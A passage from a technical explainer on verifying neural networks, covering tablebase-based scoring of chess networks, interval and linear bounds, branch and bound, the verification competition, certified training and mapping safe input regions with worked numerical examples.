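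This comparison covers only the points in the table. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between them, and the advisory that scores highest inside a cell may not score highest at any corner. Suppose advisory A scores 10 at one point and 0 at the next, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 6 at both. Halfway between, A and B each score 5, so C scores highest. For this reason, Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test and "not a verification". Rounding to the nearest table point would avoid this problem but would make the advisories cruder.

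### Solved games

Some chess endgames are small enough for a computer to solve completely by working backwards from checkmate. An endgame tablebase stores the result of perfect play for every position it covers, and the moves that achieve that result. Public tablebases cover positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings, but the full game remains unsolved.

This makes it possible to score a learned chess player exactly. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program whose neural network learned from games against itself. They used nine types of endgame with three or four pieces and tested every position in which a wrong move could change the result. A mistake was any move that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They tested an early, weak network and a strong one, each with and without a search of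 400 simulations per move. Adding up their counts gives these totals:

| Player | Mistakes in 20,687,264 positions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network alone | 2,062,448 | 10.0% |
| Weak network with search | 171,949 | 0.83% |
| Strong network alone | 47,586 | 0.23% |
| Strong network with search | 714 | 0.0035% |

These rates have no sampling error, and the check identifies every position where a mistake occurred. With a queen against a rook, the strong network on its own went wrong in about 0.15% of winning positions but 2% of drawn ones, and drawn positions made up only 3.4% of the total. It also tended to make more mistakes in positions whose distance from checkmate was rare.

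With search, the strong network made no mistakes in the 54,031 three-piece positions, so the property "never worsens the result" is certified for them. However, Haque and colleagues treated symmetric positions as one and did not check whether the program plays them consistently, so the certificate covers only the versions of the positions they tested.

A player that never worsens the result may still shuffle its pieces in a winning position until the game is drawn. A stronger property requires every move to bring checkmate closer, whatever the opponent does. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, tested this property in two chess endgames, using networks that a language model had written. The networks succeeded in 84.9% and 100% of cases that required a one-move tactic, but only 0.57% and 9.13% of the time in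 full play against a resisting opponent, so even a perfect score on one-move tactics was poor evidence about whole games.

As endgames get larger, error rates soon have to be estimated from samples. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, enumerated three- and four-piece positions but sampled only 1% of five-piece ones. With a bishop and knight against a pawn, Leela's network, used without search, made mistakes in 3.36% of the sampled winning positions. The sample contains over a million such positions, so the estimated rate is precise to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, but it does not identify the mistakes in the other 99%.

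Researchers can look up the correct answer for those positions but not for most of a chess game, so they have to judge a player by its results against other players. Garrido Merchán did the same for full-size Connect Four and Othello, reporting win rates with 95% confidence intervals. These rates apply only to the opponents tested, and a different opponent may find a weakness that they missed, as has happened in Go.

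## Proving a property over a continuous region

When a region contains too many inputs to list, verifiers calculate bounds on the network's output that hold for every input in it. Suppose the property requires an output of at least 0. If the lower bound is 0 or more, the property holds throughout the region. If the bound is negative, the property may still hold, because the bound can be lower than every output the network produces in the region. Most verification research is about tightening these bounds without making them too slow to compute.

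A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show the main methods:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5

The property is y ≥ 0. The region contains every point with x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 0.5 and 1.

### Interval bounds

The simplest method calculates the lowest and highest value that each quantity could take, one layer at a time. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) writes each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. A layer with weights W and biases b turns them into

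μ′ = Wμ + b, r′ = |W|r

where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new ends. For the example network, the calculation has four steps:

1. The input x₁ has centre 0.5 and radius 0.5, and x₂ has centre 0.75 and radius 0.25.
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ has centre 1.25 and radius 0.75, so it lies between 0.5 and 2. The difference x₁ − x₂ has centre −0.25 and radius 0.75, so it lies between −1 and 0.5.
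3. After the ReLUs, the first unit lies between 0.5 and 2 and the second between 0 and 0.5.
4. The output is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5 and at most 2 − 0 − 0.5 = 1.5.

A lower bound of −0.5 does not prove the property. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest value of the first unit with the largest value of the second. The first requires x₁ = 0 and the second requires x₁ = 1, so no input produces both. Intervals discard every such dependency, and the error usually grows with each layer. However, they are fast to calculate, taking about as much computation as running the network twice.

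### Linear relaxation

A tighter method bounds each unit by linear functions of the inputs, which preserves some of the dependencies. The first unit needs no approximation. Its sum is never below 0.5, so ReLU(x₁ + x₂) equals x₁ + x₂ everywhere in the region. A unit whose sum keeps one sign throughout the region is called stable.

The second unit is unstable, because its sum t = x₁ − x₂ can be negative or positive. Its graph has a kink at zero, so no single straight line matches it. If t lies between l and u, the tightest straight upper bound joins the two ends of the graph:

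ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 0.5, the upper bound on the unit's output is the line (t + 1)/3. The lower bounds are 0 and t. These three lines form a triangle of area 0.25 around the graph, while the rectangle from interval bounds has area 0.75.

The second unit enters the output with a minus sign, so its upper bound gives a lower bound on y:

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/3 − 0.5 = (2/3)x₁ + (4/3)x₂ − 5/6

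Both coefficients are positive, so the right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.5, where it equals 2/3 − 5/6 = −1/6. This is better than −0.5 but still negative.

The point (0, 0.5) might be a counterexample, which we can check by running the network there. The output is 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 0, so the property holds at that point. The relaxation allowed the second unit to be as high as 1/6, but its real value there is 0.

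In a deeper network, a verifier such as CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each unit with one of its bounding lines until only the inputs remain. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bounding line for an unstable unit. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. Every choice of slopes in this range gives a sound bound, though a poor choice can make the bound looser.

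### Branch and bound

The gap between −1/6 and the network's real minimum comes entirely from the unstable unit. Splitting the region where that unit switches on removes the gap:

- If x₁ ≤ x₂, the second unit outputs 0. Then y = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.
- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit outputs x₁ − x₂. Then y = 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.5.

The lower bound for the whole region is the smaller of the two, 0, which proves the property. The bound is also exact, because the network outputs 0 at (0, 0.5). If the property were y > 0, that point would be a counterexample.

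Branch and bound repeats this for a whole network. The verifier computes a bound for the current piece of the problem and closes the piece if the bound proves the property. Otherwise, it tests a few inputs that seem likely to violate the property, stops if it finds a counterexample, and splits the piece in two if it doesn't. The procedure is complete for ReLU networks because, once every unstable unit has a fixed state, the network is linear on each piece and linear programming finds its exact minimum. With n unstable units there may be 2ⁿ pieces, so the method is practical only if good bounds close most of them early.

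In the example, the proof for each half did not need the condition that defined that half (x₁ ≤ x₂ or x₁ ≥ x₂). In deeper networks, these conditions can tighten the bounds on other units. The β-CROWN method includes them in the linear bounds by giving each one an adjustable multiplier.

A verifier can also split the input region, for example by halving the range of x₁. On the left half, x₁ is at most 0.5, so x₁ − x₂ is never positive and plain intervals give a lower bound of 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 0. On the right half, the first unit is at least 1 and the second is at most 0.5, so the lower bound is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. So one split is enough for the proof, even with plain interval bounds. Halving the range of x₂ works less well, because the lower half still has a bound of −0.5. Verifiers therefore use some computation to choose what to split.

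Sometimes a verifier can avoid splitting. The linear bound above is already non-negative wherever x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 1.25, which covers 31/32 of the region. The remaining triangle, in the corner, fits in a box with x₁ between 0 and 0.25 and x₂ between 0.5 and 0.625. In that box x₁ − x₂ is always negative, so the second unit is stable and y = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 ≥ 0. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines the methods above, and its developers added a technique of this kind in 2025. They say in the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues that it can cut problem size and running time by more than half when verifying Lyapunov functions.

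General-purpose exact solvers reach the same result by a similar route. In mixed-integer programming, the solver represents the second unit by a variable z and its on-off state by a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ t, z ≤ 0.5δ, z ≤ t + 1 − δ

Setting δ = 0 forces z = 0 and t ≤ 0, and setting δ = 1 forces z = t and t ≥ 0, so these constraints describe the ReLU exactly. The solver then minimises x₁ + x₂ − z − 0.5, first letting δ take any value from 0 to 1. The last two constraints then combine into z ≤ (t + 1)/3, the same line as before, and the minimum is again −1/6, at δ = 1/3. Since δ must be 0 or 1, the solver then minimises separately for each value and finds minima of 0 and 0.5.

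Other exact methods use techniques from logic. The verifier NeuralSAT treats the state of each unit as a true-or-false variable. When a combination of states proves impossible, the verifier adds a rule that excludes that combination from the rest of the search.

### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a property made of linear constraints is NP-complete. A fast algorithm for every case of one NP-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for all of them. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

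The proof translates logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle 3-SAT, each clause lists three conditions, such as "p is true, or q is false, or r is true", and the task is to choose truth values that satisfy every clause. One of the competition's benchmarks does this translation with random puzzles whose answers are known. Kaulen and colleagues describe its networks as having one input per variable, one hidden layer with c + 2v units for c clauses and v variables, and two outputs. An encoding with these counts works as follows:

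1. Let each input range from 0 (false) to 1 (true).
2. For the clause above, add the unit ReLU(q − p − r). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this unit equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 otherwise.
3. Let the first output be 1 minus the sum of all clause units. It reaches 1 only if every clause holds.
4. For each variable p, add ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) to the second output. This is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

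An input solves the puzzle if it produces a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0. If the property forbids such outputs, finding a counterexample means solving the puzzle, and proving the property means showing that no solution exists.

Unless a widely held belief is wrong, the theorem therefore rules out a complete verifier that is fast on every ReLU network. It also suggests why proving a property to someone else can be harder than refuting it. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but no known method gives a short, easily checked proof for every true property.

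The theorem concerns the worst case, and a trained network may look nothing like an encoded puzzle, so whether verification is feasible for a given system is an empirical question. The theorem also does not limit incomplete methods such as interval bounds, which are fast on every network and fail only when they are too loose to prove a true property. It does not imply that difficulty follows size, since an encoded puzzle with 100 variables and 500 clauses has only 700 hidden units.

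### The verification competition

The yearly competition provides the broadest evidence on that question. Its organisers run every tool on cloud machines that cost the same, and each team chooses whether its machine has a graphics processor. Research groups propose the benchmarks, which are sets of related problems, and the time limits within one benchmark may add up to about six hours. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout scores 0. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

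A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the rest form an extended track. This rule probably favours problems that several tools can already handle. In 2025 there were 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, and seven tools competed after an eighth team withdrew. The July 2026 edition had 24 regular benchmarks and thirteen tools. α,β-CROWN won both years.

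| Regular track | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 16 | 24 |
| Problems settled by α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 3,164 |
| of which proofs | 1,493 | 1,982 |
| of which counterexamples | 1,082 | 1,182 |
| Problems settled by the runner-up | 2,437 (NeuralSAT) | 3,108 (Vibecheck) |

α,β-CROWN settled about 94% of the 2026 track's 3,373 problems. The organisers had added benchmarks since 2025 and some teams had revised old ones, so the increase between the two years does not measure progress. Vibecheck was new in 2026. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8.

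SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, shows how much branch and bound contributes. It searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds, without splitting. Ladner and colleagues report that it found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs, while the winner found 1,982 proofs. Some benchmarks exaggerate this gap because they leave out problems that linear bounds can solve. On ACAS Xu, which has no such filter, SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 true properties.

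The totals are also somewhat inflated, because developers see the benchmarks in advance and tune their tools to them. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested eight complete verifiers with their default settings. He tried to verify the robustness of 79 image classifiers from earlier studies around 100 images each, which used about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time. No single verifier dominated. On handwritten-digit networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function, VeriNet settled 556 of 600 problems on CPUs, while α,β-CROWN and another GPU-based tool together settled only 319. These versions are several years old, but there is still reason to try more than one tool on a new network.

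### Why parameter count is a poor guide

Four of the competition's benchmarks show how little the number of parameters (weights and biases) reveals about difficulty.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Region in each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of distance, angles and speeds |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | Small ranges of a distance and four noise values |
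| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Changes of up to 1/255 in every value of an image |
| VGG16 | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | Changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

The image generators produce pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from each picture. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 problems in this benchmark, although its networks can be thousands of times larger than those for ACAS Xu, where the best tools settled every problem. Both benchmarks have only five inputs, so a verifier can make progress by splitting the input ranges. Halving every range once produces 32 boxes, whereas with 3,072 inputs it would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

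Having few inputs also limits how many combinations of unit states can occur. In a single layer of 300 ReLU units, each unit divides the input space along a flat boundary. With five inputs, these boundaries can cut the space into at most about 20 billion pieces, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable combinations. Deeper networks can have more pieces, but having few inputs still limits the number.

The size of the region matters because a larger region makes more units unstable. In the example network, no unit is unstable if x₁ stays below 0.5. Changing a single pixel in the input to VGG16, an image classifier, is an extreme case. The network's first layer has 3.2 million units, each reading a 3 × 3 patch of pixels, so the change affects at most 576 of them. The rest are constant and need no splitting. More units are affected in later layers, but the problem is still much smaller than one would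 expect from the network's 138 million parameters. This advantage disappears if the whole image may change.

Some regions in these problems are very small. In a benchmark on indoor robots, the region covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, or turns of about 0.00025 degrees. A proof over such a region is valid, but a robot would leave the region almost at once.

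Architecture also affects how hard a network is to verify. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses a step called attention to calculate how much weight each patch should give to the others. Attention multiplies and exponentiates quantities that all depend on the input, and unlike a ReLU, these operations do not become linear after a finite number of splits. The competition's transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with a simpler one to make verification easier. They also removed images that a simple linear method could verify or for which an attack had found a counterexample, leaving 200 difficult problems with a limit of 100 seconds each. The winner in 2026 left 209 problems unsettled across the whole track, at least 91 of them in other benchmarks, so it settled at least 82 of these 200. These networks label only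 about 60% of their test images correctly and are far smaller than transformers in ordinary use.

In König's results, a network's architecture also seems to affect how many problems the tools can settle. For digit classifiers with ReLUs, the three tools that run on graphics processors together settled 2,308 of 2,500 problems. When the networks also contained max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest of several values, the tools settled 128 of 400. Those 400 problems came from four networks that may have differed in other ways, so max-pooling may not be the only cause.

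Even networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. A benchmark called Relusplitter rewrites networks so that stable units become unstable while the outputs stay the same. In the example network, the first unit always equals a = x₁ + x₂. The expression ReLU(a − 1) − ReLU(1 − a) + 1 also equals a but uses two unstable units, so substituting it raises the number of units that may need a split from one to three.

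### Training for provability

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on its weights, so a developer can train a network to be easier to verify. Ordinary training reduces a loss L, which measures how wrong the network's answer is for each training image. Robust training tries to reduce the highest loss in a region around each image, usually a box in which each pixel value may change by up to ε. Finding that highest loss exactly is as hard as verification, so training methods approximate it.

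Adversarial training searches the box for a bad point and uses the loss there, which underestimates the worst case. The resulting networks resist attacks better but come with no guarantee. Certified training uses a verifier's bounds, which overestimate the worst case. The most successful methods use interval bounds:

1. Propagate the box through the network to get intervals for the scores.
2. For each wrong label, calculate a lower bound on how far the correct label's score exceeds it.
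3. Calculate the loss as if every one of these margins were at its lower bound. This is the verified loss, L_ver.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce κL + (1 − κ)L_ver.

In the original version, κ falls gradually from 1 to 0 while ε grows to its full size, because training is unstable if the box starts large. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, call it perhaps surprising that such loose bounds currently give the best results. A likely reason is that training changes the network until interval bounds are reasonably tight for it. After training, researchers measure certified accuracy with a complete verifier, whose bounds are much tighter.

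Training a network to keep its output intervals narrow lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. The likely reason, given the formula r′ = |W|r, is that training has to shrink weights or switch units off, and both restrict what the network can learn. Six recent classifiers that Ladner and colleagues list among the best available show how large the loss is. For each network, the verifier had 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images. "Wide" marks a version with wider layers, and TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

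| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

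Ordinary training can reach well over 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Training for certification against changes of 8/255, which people barely notice, lowers accuracy by around 40 percentage points, and only about a third of the test images get a certificate.

At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but it may be the more robust of the two. Depending on the images in the undecided column, its true robust accuracy lies between 60.28% and 74.61%, and the standard network's lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. The reported certified accuracy depends partly on the verifier's time limit.

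At 8/255, fewer images are undecided even though the boxes are four times as wide. Training for a larger ε probably tightens the interval bounds more, which makes the trained network easier to analyse. The number of undecided images can evidently depend more on the network's weights than on the size of the region.

Developers can choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up for higher certified accuracy. A popular method, MTL-IBP, minimises a weighted average of the verified loss and the adversarial loss. Another, SABR, propagates a smaller box placed around an adversarial example found by an attack. In both, one setting controls the balance between the two accuracies. Researchers have usually published results for a single value of that setting per method, so comparisons depend on which value each team chose.

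Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos instead searched automatically for each method's best available trade-offs, the settings where neither ordinary nor certified accuracy can rise without lowering the other. They found that many published results were poorly tuned and that recent progress was smaller than the original papers had claimed, especially for larger ε. SABR generally did better where ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high. The best training method may therefore depend on which kind of accuracy matters more to the developer.

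## Dividing the domain into proven, refuted and undecided parts

A network with a counterexample may still satisfy the property almost everywhere else, so a developer who wants to use it where it works needs a map of the domain. The bounding methods that verifiers use for proofs can also produce this map, provided the procedure keeps going after it finds a counterexample. For a property of the form y ≥ 0, it has four steps:

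1. Start a list that contains one box, the whole domain.
2. Take a box from the list and calculate a lower and an upper bound on the output over it.
3. If the lower bound is 0 or more, label the box proven. If the upper bound is below 0, label it refuted.
4. If neither holds, split the box in two and add both halves to the list. If the box has already reached the smallest size allowed, label it undecided.

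### A map of the unit square

The earlier network with two ReLU units is small enough to map by hand:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5

The property is still y ≥ 0, but both inputs now range from 0 to 1.

Interval bounds prove the upper two of the square's four quarters. In the upper left quarter, the first unit is at least 0.5 and the second is always 0, so the lower bound is 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 0. In the upper right quarter, the first unit is at least 1 and the second is at most 0.5, so the lower bound is also 0. The lower two quarters both have a lower bound of −1 and a positive upper bound, so they remain undecided.

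Cutting those two quarters into cells of side 0.25 gives two rows of four. Linear bounds and a ReLU split then produce these results:

- **x₂ from 0 to 0.25, all four cells.** The upper bound is 0, and the output can reach 0 only on the top edge of a cell. These cells are refuted apart from their edges.
- **x₂ from 0.25 to 0.5, x₁ above 0.5.** The second unit is on throughout both cells, so y = 2x₂ − 0.5, which is never negative. Linear bounds prove both cells.
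- **Both inputs from 0.25 to 0.5.** The second unit is unstable, and the linear lower bound is −0.125. Splitting on the unit gives y = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 where it is off and y = 2x₂ − 0.5 where it is on. Neither can be negative in this cell, so the split proves it.
- **x₁ from 0 to 0.25, x₂ from 0.25 to 0.5.** The second unit is off throughout, so y = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which ranges from −0.25 to 0.25. This cell remains undecided.

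| Method | Smallest side | Proven | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Intervals | 0.25 | 50% | 6.25% | 43.75% |
| Linear bounds | 0.25 | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Linear bounds and ReLU splitting | 0.25 | 68.75% | 25% | 6.25% |

The bounds on the last cell are already exact, so better bounds cannot settle it. The line x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 crosses the cell diagonally, and the property holds on one side and fails on the other. Half of the cell is safe, so the true safe share of the square is 68.75% + 3.125% = 71.875%.

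If we cut this cell into four, one piece is proven, one is refuted and two remain undecided. Each round of cutting halves the undecided area but doubles the number of undecided cells, so boxes with sides parallel to the axes always leave some area along a diagonal boundary undecided.

### Why undecided cells gather at the boundary

An inexact bound can still settle a cell. If the output is at least 0.3 throughout a cell, a lower bound that is 0.2 too low is still positive and proves the property there. Near the boundary where the property stops holding, the output is close to zero, so a small error can leave a cell undecided. If the boundary passes through a cell, the cell contains both passing and failing inputs, and neither "proven" nor "refuted" would be correct for the whole cell.

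The number of cells that the boundary crosses grows quickly with the number of inputs. The boundary usually has one dimension fewer than the domain, like a line across a square or a surface through a cube. If each input is divided into ten slices, a flat boundary that runs through the middle of a layer of cells, parallel to a side of the domain, crosses 10 cells when there are two inputs and 100 when there are three.

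| Inputs | Cells | Cells on the boundary | Growth in boundary cells when every side halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 2 times |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 16 times |
| 22 | 10²² | 10²¹ | about 2 million times |

The boundary cells make up 10% of the domain in every row. Reducing that share to about 5% doubles the number of boundary cells when there are two inputs, but multiplies it by 2 million when there are 22.

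A uniform grid also wastes effort on cells far from the boundary, which larger boxes could have settled. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) criticises existing methods for this and describes a method that fits a regression tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, to sampled outputs. The tree's questions approximate the boundary and determine where to split the domain. The method also weights each region by the probability of its inputs rather than by its volume. The two weights can differ greatly, since the undecided 6.25% of the unit square could contain almost none or nearly all of the inputs that occur in use.

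### Why an exact map is hard to compute

A verifier that finds a counterexample in each of two networks gives both the same verdict, even if one fails only in a tiny area and the other in many large ones. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, therefore studied how to count the inputs that violate a property. In a continuous domain, the count becomes a volume.

They showed that this problem is #P-complete. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem. For the 3-SAT puzzles that researchers encode as networks, the NP problem is to decide whether any choice of truth values for the v variables satisfies every clause, and the #P problem is to count how many of the 2ᵛ choices do. Counting can be hard even when deciding is easy. If each clause has two conditions instead of three, a computer can quickly decide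 whether a solution exists, but no known method counts the solutions quickly in every case.

A map must show where the regions are as well as their total size. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) define the enumeration problem as finding every input in the domain where the property holds. An exact answer would also give the number of such inputs, so enumeration is #P-hard. They add that no fast deterministic method can guarantee even a rough count, within a constant factor, unless P = NP, because a rough count would still show whether any such input exists, and deciding that is already NP-complete.

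The splitting procedure avoids this difficulty by leaving some cells undecided. An exact version, which calls a verifier on every box until no box is mixed, took 196 to 234 minutes on three networks with only two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units.

Other researchers call the safe set a preimage, the set of inputs that a network maps to a given set of outputs. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) points out that two groups independently began work on the same problem under different names. They approximate the answer differently, and only one approach produces a certified region.

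### Labelling boxes from samples

The approximate method that Marzari and colleagues propose, ε-ProVe, follows the splitting procedure but replaces the proven bounds with samples:

1. Draw 3,500 random inputs from the box and run the network on each.
2. If every output satisfies the property, label the box safe. If every output violates it, label the box unsafe.
3. If the results are mixed, split the box and repeat, up to a maximum number of splits.

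Running a network takes much less computation than bounding its outputs, so the method is fast. The table shows three of the test problems. The ACAS Xu property is that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship.

| Network | Inputs | Boxes labelled safe | Share labelled safe | Safe share by another method | Time for ε-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
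| Small test network | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1%, exact count | 0.4 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25%, from a million samples | 26.9 s |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 845 | 52.95% | 55.93%, from a million samples | 75.5 s |

Simple sampling took about half a second to estimate the share of safe inputs for each of the larger networks. Unlike ε-ProVe, it doesn't show where those inputs are.

The method's speed depends heavily on where it splits the domain. The rule used for these results picks the input and the cutting point that best separate the passing samples from the failing ones. On the same ACAS Xu problem, picking an input at random and cutting at the passing samples' mean value for that input produced 31,515 boxes and took five minutes.

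The guarantee for each box is statistical. If more than 0.5% of a box fails, the chance that 3,500 independent samples all pass is less than 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about 2.4 in 100 million. Even if the method tests 10,000 boxes, the chance of labelling even one such box safe is at most about 0.02%. Marzari and colleagues derive this guarantee from a classical result on tolerance limits, which uses a sample to predict the range of most future values.

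A box labelled safe may therefore contain failures in up to 0.5% of its volume. Marzari and colleagues checked this on another two-input network by running an exact counter on all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had labelled safe. Two contained failures, in 0.031% and 0.0488% of their volume. A sample of 3,500 points would miss failures that rare about 34% and 18% of the time, respectively, so a few such boxes are expected. Both boxes were less than 0.003 wide in one direction, which suggests they lay close to the boundary, where the method splits most often.

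Despite their label, these boxes belong to the estimated region because the guarantee is a statistical bound. Failures can still occur, and the bound does not identify where.

The theorem for ε-ProVe also guarantees that the labelled area is close to the true safe area, but at these settings only if every box covers more than 0.5% of the domain. One of the 252 boxes covers less than a millionth of the domain, so the close agreement with the exact counts is an experimental result that the theorem does not guarantee.

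A statistical map can still help developers obtain a proof. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) concerns networks that learn which states of a controlled system are safe. An approximate enumeration guides their training, and formal verification then provides the final guarantee.

### Polytopes proven safe

Linear bounds can prove much more if the proven regions do not have to be boxes. Over the whole unit square, the linear bound for the example network is

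y ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 1

The right-hand side is −1 at the origin, so it does not prove the property for the whole square. But it is non-negative wherever x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 2, which covers half the square. A single calculation on the whole square therefore certifies the same share as computing interval bounds separately on each of its four quarters.

Splitting on the second unit then gives the exact safe set as two polytopes, which are regions with flat sides:

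- x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5, which covers 43.75% of the square
- x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ ≥ 0.25, which covers 28.125%

They add up to 71.875%, the full safe share, which boxes could only approach.

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to larger networks. In each piece of the domain, it keeps the polytope where the linear lower bound satisfies the property. Together, these polytopes form an under-approximation of the safe set, because every point in them is safe. Linear upper bounds produce an over-approximation, which contains every safe point and perhaps some unsafe ones. The region outside the over-approximation is refuted, and the gap between the two approximations is undecided.

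PREMAP adapts the methods of robustness verifiers to this purpose. These verifiers adjust the slopes of their bounding lines to raise the bound at the worst point, whereas PREMAP adjusts them to enlarge the polytope. It then splits the piece with the largest estimated volume of safe inputs outside its polytope. PREMAP splits the input ranges when there are few inputs and splits on ReLU units when there are many, preferring units that divide the piece into two parts of similar volume. The split surface in a deep network may be bent, so PREMAP approximates it with a flat one. The volume estimates come from samples, but they affect only the order of the work and the quality of the map, not the proof of each polytope.

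Zhang and colleagues first compared PREMAP with an exact method on a network that assigns a position to one of four parking areas. The network has two inputs and two hidden layers of ten units each. On average, the exact method took 53 minutes and returned 13 polytopes. PREMAP returned four in about a second, covering 94.5% of the true set. Its over-approximation was 8.1% larger than the true set, which leaves an undecided gap of about 14% of the set's size. For nine networks that advise aircraft on vertical collision avoidance, the exact method averaged 106 minutes. PREMAP took 11 seconds to cover 91% of the true set, with 15 polytopes instead of 131.

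The exact method could not handle larger controllers. For one of these, with two hidden layers of 256 units, PREMAP needed 211 to 677 polytopes to cover 75% of the safe set, depending on the size of the region. The number of polytopes rises steeply as the target coverage approaches 100%, as expected if most of the remaining volume lies near the boundary.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a handwritten-digit classifier with 784 input pixels. When every pixel could change by up to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, PREMAP covered 75% of the correctly classified part of the region with 563 polytopes in about six minutes. It did much worse when the pixels in a small patch could take any value. For a central patch of 4 × 4 pixels, it covered only 43% with 678 polytopes.

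With a smaller change of 0.04 per pixel, α,β-CROWN ran for over four minutes and returned "unknown", while PREMAP covered the whole region, up to sampling error, with two polytopes in three seconds. These results are compatible because α,β-CROWN has to prove the property at every point in the region. PREMAP certifies its polytopes but estimates their coverage from samples, so they can leave out a part of the region too small for the samples to detect.

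### Keeping the table where the network fails

Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, used a map of this kind to design a complete system. It was meant to replace most of the 4-gigabyte ACAS Xu table with neural networks and keep the original table wherever the networks disagree with it. They considered only aircraft at the same altitude and fixed the speeds at 438 feet per second for the ownship and 414 for the intruder. The table's grid lines divided the space of the remaining inputs (distance, angle and heading) into 304,000 boxes.

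The property is that the network agrees with the table, including at points between table entries. Within each box, the network may produce only advisories that the table gives at the box's corners. In 87% of the boxes, all corners have the same advisory, so the network must give exactly that one. In the rest, any corner's advisory is acceptable.

Damour and colleagues first ran DeepPoly, a fast verifier that uses linear relaxation, on every box, which took 14 to 16 minutes for each set of networks. They then ran two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, on the boxes DeepPoly left undecided, which took 48 to 63 hours. DeepPoly succeeded quickly where the advisories' scores were far apart and failed where they were close, mainly in encounters that call for a turn. The difficult boxes were again near a boundary, this time between two advisories.

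The procedure does not split boxes any further, so the network may agree with the table in most of a failed box. Damour and colleagues still keep the table for the whole box. In flight, a checking module finds the box that contains the current encounter and uses the table if that box is on the failed list, and the network otherwise.

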